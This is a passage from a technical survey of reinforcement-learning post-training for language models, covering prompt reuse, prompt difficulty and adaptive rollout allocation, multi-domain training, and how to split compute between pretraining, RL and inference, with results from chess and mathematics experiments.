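How heavily a run reuses its prompts depends on both the number of passes and the number of answers the policy samples per prompt in each pass, which may be 8 or 512. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared training sets of 6,000 and 500 problems in the *IsoCompute Playbook*. The best number of samples per prompt was 512 with the larger set but 256 with the smaller one, where the policy overfitted at 512 and validation performance fell.

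A run that generates 10 million rollouts, with 32 prompts per batch and 512 samples per prompt, makes about 3 passes through a set of 6,000 problems or 39 passes through a set of 500. Each problem gets about 1,700 answers in the larger set and 20,000 in the smaller one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best allocation for small sets shifts toward more prompts per batch, fewer samples per prompt and fewer updates.

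New answers to a problem also stop being useful to GRPO once the policy solves it every time. The policy may memorize the final answer to a problem without learning how to solve it. A whole number from 0 to 999 takes only about 10 bits to specify, so enough pass-or-fail scores could reveal the answer even though the policy never sees it.

Overfitting can begin well before 100 passes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy to write programs in Dafny, a language with a tool that can prove whether a program meets its specification. The run made about 13 passes through the training tasks. The reward on held-out tasks peaked at step 430, after which the policy improved only on the training tasks.

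Repetition does not correct a faulty reward either. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a policy trained with correct mathematics answers improved on average across benchmarks for about three passes. When every answer was incorrect, performance peaked after about one pass and then declined. A reward model with a consistent bias, for example toward long answers, would also make the same error on each new answer it scored. The finding that 25 passes do little harm may therefore not apply to learned rewards.

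### Training on several domains at once

Khatri and colleagues trained their 8B policy on mathematics and coding together, with verifiable rewards for both. The fitted ceiling for mathematics was 0.595, compared with 0.610 when training on mathematics alone, a difference within their margin of error. The policy took 2,896 GPU-hours to make half its eventual gain in mathematics, compared with 2,542 for mathematics alone, although some of that compute went to coding problems. The ceiling for coding was 0.615, but without a run on coding alone, it isn't clear whether the mixture helped or hurt coding.

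Yin and colleagues varied the prompt source and reward type while keeping the total at 5,000 prompts. The last column shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
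| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Half mathematics with automatic check, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

With a reward model, replacing half the mathematics prompts with chat prompts hardly changed the MATH500 score and raised the chat win rate by almost 20 points. Training only on chat prompts improved mathematics and coding about as much as training on mathematics did. Training with the automatic check still scored slightly higher on the hardest mathematics problems, with 14.3% on AIME compared with 11.7% for training on chat.

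The large coding gain from mathematics prompts is surprising, because Tan and colleagues found almost no improvement on HumanEval after mathematics training. The results may differ perhaps because the Qwen3 base model was initially poor at answering coding questions in the test's chat format, and any RL training fixed this. An error analysis showed that the gains on MATH500 came mainly from better reasoning, not formatting, but it did not cover coding.

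*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a policy trained on several domains with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 problems from AIME 2025. The multi-domain policy did better on 16 problems, worse on 11, and tied on 3. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than 40% of the time. The result shows no clear benefit from mixing domains and little sign of harm.

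The order of the domains can also matter, and an order that works for one pair may be a poor choice for another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on mathematics and then science worked better than training on both together, while for logic and science, mixing worked best. Science training lowered performance on logic by 5.1% when it came after the logic training and by 7.6% when it came before.

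### More kinds of task

*RLVE* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that variety can matter more than the number of prompts. It trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments in separate runs. Each environment generates problems of one type and checks the answers. Every model did better on 50 unseen environments when trained on more environments. Even one environment can generate unlimited new problems, so the improvement came from having more types of problem.

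Other studies also suggest that variety helps, but their evidence is weaker. In *Forge* (2026), training on 10 tasks instead of 3 raised the average score on unfamiliar tests only slightly, from 53.0 to 53.6, but each task had less than a third as much data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments led to better mathematics scores and coding pass@10 than training on 25,000 real coding problems. Variety may not have caused this difference, since one set was synthetic and the other was real.

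*EnvFactory* (2026) increased the number of tool-use environments for supervised fine-tuning and RL from 50 to 75 and then to 85. Performance improved each time, but by less the second time. That increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the first, so the smaller gain does not necessarily indicate diminishing returns.

Adding environments can also make performance worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work with images, using up to 200 environments and a fixed amount of compute. As they added environments, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell.

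To find out why, they made two versions of the same tasks, one with images and one with text descriptions. With text, policies each trained on one environment scored 70.4 on average, and a single policy trained on all the environments scored 69.5. With images, the separate policies averaged 48.4 and the single policy 43.2. The image versions also produced more strongly conflicting updates, where learning one task pushed the policy's weights in the wrong direction for another.

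These results are compatible with the gains in *RLVE*, since mixing did little harm when the agents worked with text. Zhu and colleagues then chose 30 environments that together covered all the core skills in the full set, and avoided tasks that were redundant or produced conflicting updates. Training on these 30 worked better than training on all 200.

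## Prompt difficulty and uneven sampling

How much a policy can learn from a prompt depends on the prompt's difficulty. Difficulty here is measured by the pass rate p, the chance that the current policy answers correctly, rather than by how hard a person would find the question. The same problem can be too hard for a 1B policy and trivial for a 70B one, and its difficulty changes during training.

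### Why a pass rate near one half gives the most signal

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and zero when the policy is always right or always wrong. The same quantity appears in the gradient. Let g_right be the average direction in which to change the weights to make the policy's correct answers more likely, and g_wrong the same for its wrong answers. The direction that raises p fastest is then

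p(1 − p) × (g_right − g_wrong)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which replaces p(1 − p) with its square root. The table shows the average signal per sample as a share of its maximum. The signal is the same at a pass rate of p as at 1 − p.

| Pass rate p | Without dividing | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 5% | 19% | 44% |
| 10% | 36% | 60% |
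| 25% | 75% | 87% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that g_right and g_wrong differ by the same amount on every prompt, which nobody has shown. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a weaker statement, that the GRPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards.

The division also changes what training maximizes, as Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Without the division, training maximizes the average of p across prompts. An idealized GRPO with very large groups maximizes the average of arcsin(√p), so a small rise in p counts 2.3 times as much when p is 5% as when it is 50%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective to the plain average.

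Training experiments support the preference for prompts of medium difficulty. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B mathematics model with verifiable rewards, restricting separate runs to prompts in different ranges of the model's current pass rate. The run on prompts with pass rates between 25% and 75% gained the most. Runs on only easier or only harder prompts did substantially worse than a run on all prompts.

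A prompt's training signal rises and falls as the policy learns. A prompt with a 5% success rate may reach 50% after hundreds of updates and 95% later, so a selection of prompts made before training goes out of date.

The best difficulty also depends on the goal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that raising pass@N requires gains on prompts with p near 1/N. For pass@64, that is about 1.6%, where the undivided signal is only 6% of its maximum. Scarce labels may be another reason to choose hard prompts, as *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) argues for GRPO. A hard prompt can stay useful for longer because its pass rate still has to rise through the middle range.

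### Dropping, replacing and retiring prompts

The simplest intervention is to drop prompts whose answers all get the same reward. These prompts add nothing to the reward gradient, but they shrink the update if they stay in the average. If 20 of 48 prompts are like this, averaging over the other 28 makes the update 1.7 times as large. When Khatri and colleagues compared design choices one at a time, dropping these prompts raised the fitted ceiling. When they later removed only this step from their full recipe, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin of error.

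Prompts whose responses all receive the same reward still affect training if the objective includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its word choices. On the hard problems in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, these two terms made training unstable. Excluding the identical-reward prompts from both terms helped, but removing the terms entirely worked better. On the easy problems, the policy did best with both terms.

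DAPO also samples more prompts to refill the batch. At a pass rate of 5%, only about a third of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers, so filling the batch takes about three times as many prompts. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, included the discarded rollouts in their count. In six of eight settings with automatically checked mathematics problems, DAPO needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many rollouts as GRPO to reach the same accuracy, and in the other two it never reached that accuracy. In these tests, the benefit of having a full batch for every update did not make up for the extra sampling.

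Khatri and colleagues also permanently removed prompts from training once the policy's pass rate reached 0.9. In a short comparison, this also raised the fitted ceiling, though they classify such choices as mainly affecting speed. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 still gives 36% of the maximum signal if advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, but that share usually falls soon afterward.

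Retiring solved prompts from training is safe only if the policy can still solve them later. In a GRPO run by Kim and colleagues, when a 1.5B policy fully solved a prompt in its second pass through the data, it fully solved it again in the third 81% of the time. Some of the other cases may be bad luck rather than forgetting, since a policy with a 98% pass rate gets 128 answers in a row right only 8% of the time. In a run with their own sampling method, permanently removing prompts that the policy solved on every trial attempt cut rollouts per step by 23% and hardly changed peak accuracy (46.8% against 46.9%).

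A developer can also order the prompts from easy to hard, so that each one comes up when the policy can learn from it. The order is usually based on pass rates measured before training, which become less accurate as the policy improves. Tan and colleagues trained all their policies in this order, so their results cannot show whether it helped.

### Mixing hard and easy problems

Selecting prompts by their signal does not account for what happens to the prompts left out. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of 5,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The starting model had failed the hard problems in all 128 attempts, while its pass rates were 30% to 60% on the easy problems and 60% to 90% on the very easy ones.

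| Training set | Result |
|---|---|
| All hard | Substantial forgetting on easy and very easy problems |
| Half hard, half easy | Little forgetting, and only slightly worse on hard problems |
| Half hard, a quarter easy, a quarter very easy | No better than half and half, and sometimes worse on both hard and easy problems |

Halving the number of hard problems in training only slightly reduced performance on hard problems. This suggests that the policy was learning nothing from many of them, presumably because the groups of answers sampled for them rarely included a correct one.

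The forgetting is a harm that p(1 − p) does not measure. Easy problems give the policy a stronger signal, but they also penalize updates that damage what it can already do. The runs had no KL penalty, and forgetting might be milder with one.

The result for very easy problems is harder to interpret because the total stayed at 5,000, so adding them meant removing half of the easy ones. The drop in performance may come from having fewer problems in the most useful range rather than from the very easy ones themselves.

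### Adaptive allocation, step by step

Instead of choosing which prompts to keep, a developer can give some prompts more rollouts than others while holding the total constant. Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, plan this over a whole run. Their method, CERO, tries to maximize

Σ [1 − exp(−η × q_i × n_i)]

where n_i is the total number of rollouts for prompt i, q_i is an estimate of its p(1 − p), and η determines how quickly extra rollouts lose value.

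To estimate p, CERO keeps a probability distribution over its possible values, called a Beta distribution, with two counts. The count a is one plus the number of right answers so far, and b is one plus the number of wrong ones. The expected value of p(1 − p) is then

q = a × b / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

A prompt with no attempts has a q of 0.167. Four right answers in eight raise it to 0.227, and eight wrong answers lower it to 0.082. The algorithm then works as follows:

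1. Give every prompt a priority, and set one price for rollouts across the whole run.
2. When a prompt comes up, sample the maximum number of answers if its priority is above the price, and none otherwise.
3. Check the answers, update a and b, and recalculate q.
4. Lower the prompt's priority if it received more rollouts than its current q justifies, and raise it if it received fewer.
5. Once enough answers have accumulated, make an ordinary GRPO update.
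6. After each pass through the prompts, raise the price if the run is using up its budget too fast, and lower it if too slowly.

The experiments averaged 8 rollouts per prompt, with a maximum of 16, so spending the full budget means sampling about half of the prompts in a typical pass and skipping the rest. A skipped prompt's priority rises, so it can be sampled later.

The formula for diminishing returns has little effect at the settings used. With η at 0.001 or 0.002, giving 100 rollouts to a prompt with a q of 0.2 lowers the value of the next rollout by only 2% to 4%, so in practice a rollout's value depends mostly on q.

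The method's main weakness is that it counts old answers as much as new ones. If the policy failed a prompt 32 times early on and has now solved it 16 times in a row, the formula gives a q of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, although the policy probably has little left to learn from that prompt. Zong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the method can fall short of the best possible plan, but they assume that q never changes.

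### Three methods compared

Kim and colleagues' method, Pilot-Commit, avoids stale difficulty estimates by testing prompts just before using them. It takes three times as many prompts as the update needs and samples a few answers to each. It then keeps the prompts with a pass rate between 12.5% and 75% and samples the remaining answers only for those. The range extends further below 50% than above it because pass rates tend to rise during training, so a prompt at 15% will probably move toward 50%, while one at 85% has already moved past it.

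*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaRoll-GRPO, which chooses each rollout based on the scores of the earlier ones in the same batch. It uses the same kind of Beta estimate as CERO but starts afresh with every batch. Before training, the researchers build a table of the best next choice for every possible combination of right and wrong answers, and the run looks up each decision there.

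All three methods used verifiable rewards.

| Study | Policies | GRPO baseline | Length of training | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Four, 1.5B to 7B | 8 samples per prompt | 500 updates | 1.5 to 6.0 points, averaged over four mathematics competitions |
| Kim and colleagues, large groups | Four, 1.5B to 14B | 64 or 128 samples per prompt | 500 to 1,000 updates | Same accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts |
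| Kim and colleagues, small groups | Same four | 16 samples per prompt | 500 to 1,000 updates | Same accuracy with 1.0 to 1.4 times fewer rollouts |
| Moradi Kalarde and colleagues | Four, 1.5B to 8B | 8 samples per prompt | One pass | 0.2 to 11.2 points on single tests of mathematics, logic or common sense |

The gains in points and the savings in rollouts are not comparable. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rollouts. The 11.2-point gain also comes from a small test set. The scores are consistent with 170 questions, which would make the gain 19 more correct answers. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose among six versions of their objective by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the chosen version's score. Even so, AdaRoll-GRPO improved all 42 combinations of policy, dataset and training method that they tried, including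 those that used DAPO.

The methods differ in which prompts they give more rollouts. CERO moves rollouts away from prompts that the policy always solves. AdaRoll-GRPO maximizes the lowest reward variance in the batch, so it often gives those prompts extra rollouts, which may produce a wrong answer. Both beat uniform sampling despite this difference, so their success is only weak evidence that prompts with a solve rate near one half should get the most samples. Both also produce more groups with a mix of right and wrong answers.

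Kim and colleagues' tests of their own thresholds support the same conclusion. Removing the upper limit of 75% made little difference to final accuracy, while removing the lower limit reduced it slightly. Most of the benefit may come from avoiding prompts that the policy cannot solve or has completely mastered, rather than from aiming for the exact middle of the difficulty range.

### The cost of estimating the pass rate

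All three comparisons count the rollouts used to estimate p. CERO and AdaRoll-GRPO estimate it from rollouts they also train on, so they need no extra ones. With 64 samples per prompt and 128 prompts per update, Pilot-Commit needs 12,288 rollouts per update, compared with 8,192 for GRPO. It samples 16 answers to each of 384 prompts, then 48 more to each of the 128 it keeps.

Pilot-Commit still reached the target accuracy sooner on the 14B policy. Each step took 299 seconds instead of 248, but the rollout totals imply that it needed about 175 steps instead of 500, or roughly 15 hours of training instead of 34. With 16 samples per prompt, however, the trial answers made up half of each kept prompt's rollouts, and the method saved nothing on the 14B policy.

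Screening also uses up prompts faster. GRPO reached higher accuracy than Pilot-Commit for the same number of prompts used, so Pilot-Commit suits developers who are short of compute better than those who are short of prompts.

AdaRoll-GRPO has overhead that a count of rollouts leaves out. Each choice depends on earlier scores, so the method cannot generate all the answers at once, which could be slow when answers are long. Its lookup table also grows very quickly with the numbers of prompts and rollouts. In the setup described for the 8B policy, a batch has four prompts and each processor allocates 16 rollouts, which gives up to about 4 billion combinations. Doubling both numbers raises the limit to about 10^24, so a batch of hundreds of prompts would need an approximation or many separate small tables.

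### Longer runs and larger models

The evidence covers models of up to 14B parameters and runs of up to 1,000 updates, far short of the 7,400 updates in Khatri and colleagues' longest run. With large groups, Pilot-Commit's savings did not decline with model size. They were 1.5 times for the three smaller policies and 1.9 times for the 14B one. CERO gained least on its largest policy, but that policy was also a specialized mathematics model, so size may not be the reason.

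Longer training could favor adaptive methods because more prompts become too easy as training continues. In one of Zong and colleagues' GRPO runs, the share of prompts with both right and wrong answers fell sharply partway through. But dropping and retiring prompts addresses the same problem much more simply, and none of the three studies compares its method with GRPO plus both steps. Khatri and colleagues' runs also suggest that a choice that helps on its own can add little to a good recipe. Until someone runs that comparison for several thousand updates, it is safer to treat adaptive allocation as a way to learn faster than as a way to raise the performance ceiling.

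### Learned rewards have no pass rate

A reward model gives a continuous score, so there is no p to estimate. Two answers rarely get exactly the same score, so dropping groups with identical rewards would remove almost nothing. GRPO can also magnify trivial differences. Two answers that score 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1.

The obvious substitute for p(1 − p) is the variance of the scores. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) tried this in a preliminary experiment on an arithmetic puzzle, with continuous rewards for steps of reasoning. Choosing prompts with high predicted variance worked better than choosing them at random. Kim and colleagues say the most immediate open problem for their method is extending it to noisy signals such as learned reward models.

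The variance in reward across answers to a prompt includes the reward model's errors. Suppose that answers to one prompt have a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, and answers to another have 0.5 and 3. A rule that favors high-variance prompts would choose the second, because its total variance is 3.5 compared with 2. Yet only a seventh of that variance reflects real quality, compared with half for the first prompt. Such a rule could direct the most rollouts to the prompts where the reward model is least reliable, and so speed up over-optimization.

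Scoring each answer by whether it beats a fixed reference answer would restore something like a pass rate. But Shen, Liu and colleagues found that a policy can win those comparisons without being better. A developer could instead have several reward models score the same answers and favor prompts where the scores vary but the models agree on the ranking. This would filter out errors that differ between the models, but not errors they share.

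## Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

A policy learns most from prompts it solves some of the time, and pretraining largely determines how many such prompts there are when RL begins. With a fixed training budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting model but leaves less compute for RL.

Measuring the trade-off requires many models that differ only in how much pretraining and RL they had. Training that many large language models would take far too much compute, so Shen and colleagues ran the experiment with small models that play chess.

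### The chess experiment

A chess game is a sequence of moves, so a model can learn chess by next-token prediction, just as it learns text. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, there are plenty of recorded games, and a program can check every answer exactly. Even small models play well enough for differences in training to show.

The researchers followed the usual stages of language-model training. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained with GRPO on 62,000 puzzles, sampling eight answers to each and giving a verifiable reward only for fully correct solutions.

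Models of four sizes (20M, 50M, 200M and 680M) went through RL, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations, each with 1,000 to 5,000 RL updates. In the study, RL's share is its fraction of the combined compute for pretraining, SFT and RL. Every model had the same SFT, so the experiment can't show how much compute SFT should get.

### Predicting the result of RL from pretraining

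Shen and colleagues combined the log-linear law for RL compute with two properties of the starting model:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL, L is the pretraining loss (the prediction error on held-out games), N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The reference compute C_ref is 10^20 operations, so f(L) is the predicted score after that much RL. The fitted formula is

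f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

Small reductions in pretraining loss correspond to large gains after RL. A model with a loss of 0.55 would reach a pass@1 of 14%, one with 0.50 would reach 24%, and one with 0.45 would reach 43%. The models' ranking by pretraining loss closely matched their ranking by score at high RL compute, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

The slope g rises with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, and more weakly with model size. In refits that each left out one model size, a tenfold increase in tokens raised g by 0.016 to 0.019, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 0.004 to 0.014.

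Better pretraining also seems to raise the ceiling. For the 20M models, whose runs leveled off, the fitted ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings.

The law predicted runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 0.019 in pass@1. When Shen and colleagues left out every run of one model size, the error was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the 680M model. The law is therefore least reliable when extrapolated to larger models. They fitted it only to puzzles of medium difficulty, to avoid the flattening on easy ones.

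### The best RL share

For each total compute budget, the researchers looked for the split of compute between pretraining and RL that gave the highest pass@1. For the 20M model, the RL share at which runs first joined the frontier formed by these best splits rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

They then used the law to search combinations of model size and compute split that they had not trained, covering sizes from 20M to 2B parameters and about 400 splits of each budget. As the best model size grew from 50M to 680M, the best RL share rose from about 20% to 28%.

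A simple rule explains these shares. Call the gain from a tenfold increase in a stage's compute the return on that stage. At the best split, one more unit of compute must be worth the same in either stage, which requires

RL compute / pretraining compute = return on RL / return on pretraining

Leaving SFT aside, an RL share of 20% means that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would help four times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. With an RL share of 28%, it would help 2.6 times as much.

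RL's share rises because the return on pretraining falls. As a model of fixed size trains on more games, its loss approaches a floor. The return on RL also grows, because the slope g rises with pretraining tokens. When the developer can also choose a larger model, pretraining stays productive for longer, which probably explains why RL's share rises less along the fitted frontier than for the 20M model alone.

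The exact share of compute spent on RL matters little near the optimum. If the best share is 20% and the returns to pretraining and RL stay constant, using 30% instead loses only about 6% of the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found a similarly flat optimum, but the whole range of nearly optimal shares rose as the budget grew. The upward trend is therefore better established than any particular percentage.

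The shares also count arithmetic operations and would look very different in GPU time. For the 50M model, 2,000 RL updates took about 160 GPU-hours. The run used at most about 1% of the operations those GPUs can perform in that time, assuming every answer reached the length limit. A developer limited by GPU time should apply the rule to GPU-hours instead, which would mean far fewer RL operations.

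The best RL share may not keep rising as the compute budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) used a theoretical model of a simple linear classifier to optimize the compute split across all three training stages. Pretraining got the most compute, and the best RL share rose with the budget and then fell.

In this model, RL gives a reward only if six decisions in a row are correct. A policy that guesses gets the reward in 1.6% of attempts, but one that has a 90% chance of getting each decision right gets it in 53%. SFT shortens RL's slow start and improves its final result, so giving SFT more of the compute can be worthwhile at large budgets. The classifier is far simpler than a language model, and its pretrained features stay frozen during SFT and RL. But the result shows that a trend measured with a fixed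 amount of SFT could change if SFT grew too.

### Pass@16 and pretraining

A developer who cares about pass@16 should spend more on pretraining. RL raised pass@16 for the 20M chess model, quickly at first and then more slowly. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, while the same compute spent on pretraining often raised it more.

Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL to find out why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the SFT model already favored.

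When a model's most likely answer to a puzzle is wrong and RL makes it more likely, rare correct answers become even less likely. This hurts pass@16 much more than pass@1 and can cancel out the gains on other puzzles. Longer pretraining doesn't have this effect, and models with a lower pretraining loss also had a higher pass@16 after SFT.

### A mathematics model

To test the pattern on text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1B language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints, the earliest at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and then GRPO with verifiable mathematics rewards.

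As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope of the RL curve rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

The test covered one model size and did not estimate the best share of compute for RL. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, RL on the 200-billion-token checkpoint would have used less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain it. The experiment therefore supports the form of the law for language but can't confirm that the best RL share is 20% or 30%.

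### RL from early checkpoints

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied GRPO to checkpoints of a 1B model, without SFT, to test how early RL can begin. After 4 billion of the planned 50 billion pretraining tokens, RL with verifiable rewards raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL when the SFT data had one solution per problem.

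Before 10 billion tokens, success depended on the random seed, and the 18% comes from a favorable one. In an unfavorable run from the same checkpoint, the policy learned to format its answers but barely improved at solving the problems. The training reward was nearly identical in both runs, so it did not reveal the failure. Direct RL helped less on competition mathematics, where it remained behind SFT followed by RL.

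These runs continued until they stopped improving, so they show that early RL can work but not that it is a good use of compute. The listed settings allow ten passes over about 80,000 problems with 32 answers each, or 25.6 million answers. If each problem and its answer together had 300 tokens, such a run would take about three times the compute used to pretrain the model on the 4 billion tokens before it. The same compute would have pretrained the model on about 13 billion more tokens.

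In the same experiment, direct RL on the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. RL always followed SFT in the chess experiment, which may partly explain why pass@16 stayed flat there.

### Bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord bases another argument about the split on how much information each stage gives the model. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, whereas RL on checkable answers gives it only once per answer.

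Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most about that much from each token early in pretraining. Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict much of the text.

For a 10,000-token answer, pretraining therefore provides 30,000 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one. RL also takes more arithmetic per token, about 10 operations per parameter with a reference model compared with 6 in pretraining. Per unit of compute, pretraining provides up to 50,000 times as much information as RL. For a million-token answer, the ratio would be about 5 million.

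RL provides a full bit only when the policy is right half the time. The essay *bits per sample* compares the two kinds of feedback for a one-token answer at different pass rates:

| Chance of answering correctly | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from learning whether the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

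Training starts with pretraining because a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from RL. Pretraining raises the pass rate until rewards become informative. This also fits the finding that RL improves chess models faster when they are better pretrained.

### Few bits can still be valuable

The early-checkpoint experiment shows that a bit from RL can be more useful than a bit from pretraining, so RL can be worthwhile despite the ratio of 50,000 to one. At 3 bits per token, the first 4 billion tokens of pretraining provided up to 12 billion bits, and the model could then solve about 2% of the grade-school problems. RL raised the score to 18% with at most about 26 million bits, or 0.2% as many, at roughly one bit per answer.

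*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most bits in pretraining have little to do with any one task. Learning the exact wording of a forum comment does not help a model solve equations, whereas a correctness reward always concerns the task. The paper adds that RL works when the starting model needs only a small change. RL could not teach a model language from scratch. The paper presents this account as speculative, but it is consistent with the poor results from some very early checkpoints.

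Ord also warns that the ratio compares upper limits, not what models learn, and that some information is worth much more than the rest. He hypothesizes that RL will produce deep but narrow skills, because the few bits it provides concern only the trained tasks. The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues saw little improvement outside mathematics, but Yin and colleagues found that RL on chat prompts also improved mathematics and coding.

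Increasing the number of bits doesn't necessarily help either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) examines rewards for individual steps of a solution, which give more feedback than one reward for the final answer. Step rewards can improve the policy more per update but less per token, because some methods of computing them generate many extra tokens. The information argument therefore explains well why RL needs a capable starting model, but it can't determine the best RL share, which depends on how much each stage improves performance.

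### From chess to language models and human feedback

The chess percentages are a weak guide for large language models. In chess, doubling the pretraining tokens removes about 38% of the loss caused by limited data, compared with only about 18% for language models, based on the exponent from an earlier study. Returns to more data diminish more slowly in language, so the best RL share could also rise more slowly.

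The chess models' RL also used the same game as their pretraining. A language model's pretraining supports thousands of tasks, so a split chosen for one mathematics benchmark would give pretraining too little compute. RL on many kinds of task could shift the best split back toward RL.

A range of nearly optimal compute splits between pretraining and RL may transfer across model sizes more reliably than the single best split. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found this pattern for splits between SFT and RL-based training. It divided a budget of labeled examples instead of compute, because even cheap synthetic labels cost more than training on them. Human preference labels cost even more, so compute is only part of the budget for RLHF.

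A learned reward also changes how RL compute is divided. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3B policy on mathematics with GRPO and different rewards. In the settings with the highest training reward, policy updates took about 72% of RL compute with rule-based rewards and 44% with a 7B reward model, partly because running the reward model also used compute. The study had few repeated runs, and those settings often didn't give the best benchmark accuracy.

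Over-optimization is the larger obstacle to applying the chess trend to RLHF. Under the chess law, the return on RL is steady, but with a fixed reward model it drops to zero when the gold reward peaks. Beyond that point, extra compute should go to pretraining, or to a better reward model and more preference data. If the reward model stays the same, the best RL share would eventually fall as the total budget grows, whereas in chess it rises.

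## RL training compute against inference compute

A developer can also improve answers after training by spending more compute on each question. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can write several answers and let a reward model pick one. The exchange rate between training and inference is the factor K by which RL compute must grow to match the gain from multiplying inference compute by k.

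Suppose that performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of both kinds of compute, by b_inf points for each tenfold increase in inference and b_RL points for each tenfold increase in RL. The two gains are equal when b_RL × log K = b_inf × log k, which gives

K = k^a, with a = b_inf / b_RL

If the slopes are equal, using 100 times as much inference compute gives the same gain as using 100 times as much RL compute. If the inference slope is twice the RL slope, matching that gain takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Small errors in the slopes matter a lot because their ratio, a, is an exponent. If a is 1.8 instead of 2, the figure drops from 10,000 to about 4,000.

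### An early measurement in a board game

The first clean measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained agents with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and rewarded them for winning. On a 9×9 board, an agent given ten times as much training compute played equally well with about one fifteenth of the search compute.

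That makes a about 0.85, so 100 times as much search had the same effect as only about 50 times as much training. Increasing training compute by a given factor therefore helped slightly more than increasing inference compute by the same factor.

Like the video-game agents discussed earlier, the Hex agents had no pretraining. AlphaZero's feedback is also much richer than a pass-or-fail score, because the network learns to predict the moves its search selects. The rate for language models could therefore be very different.

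### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

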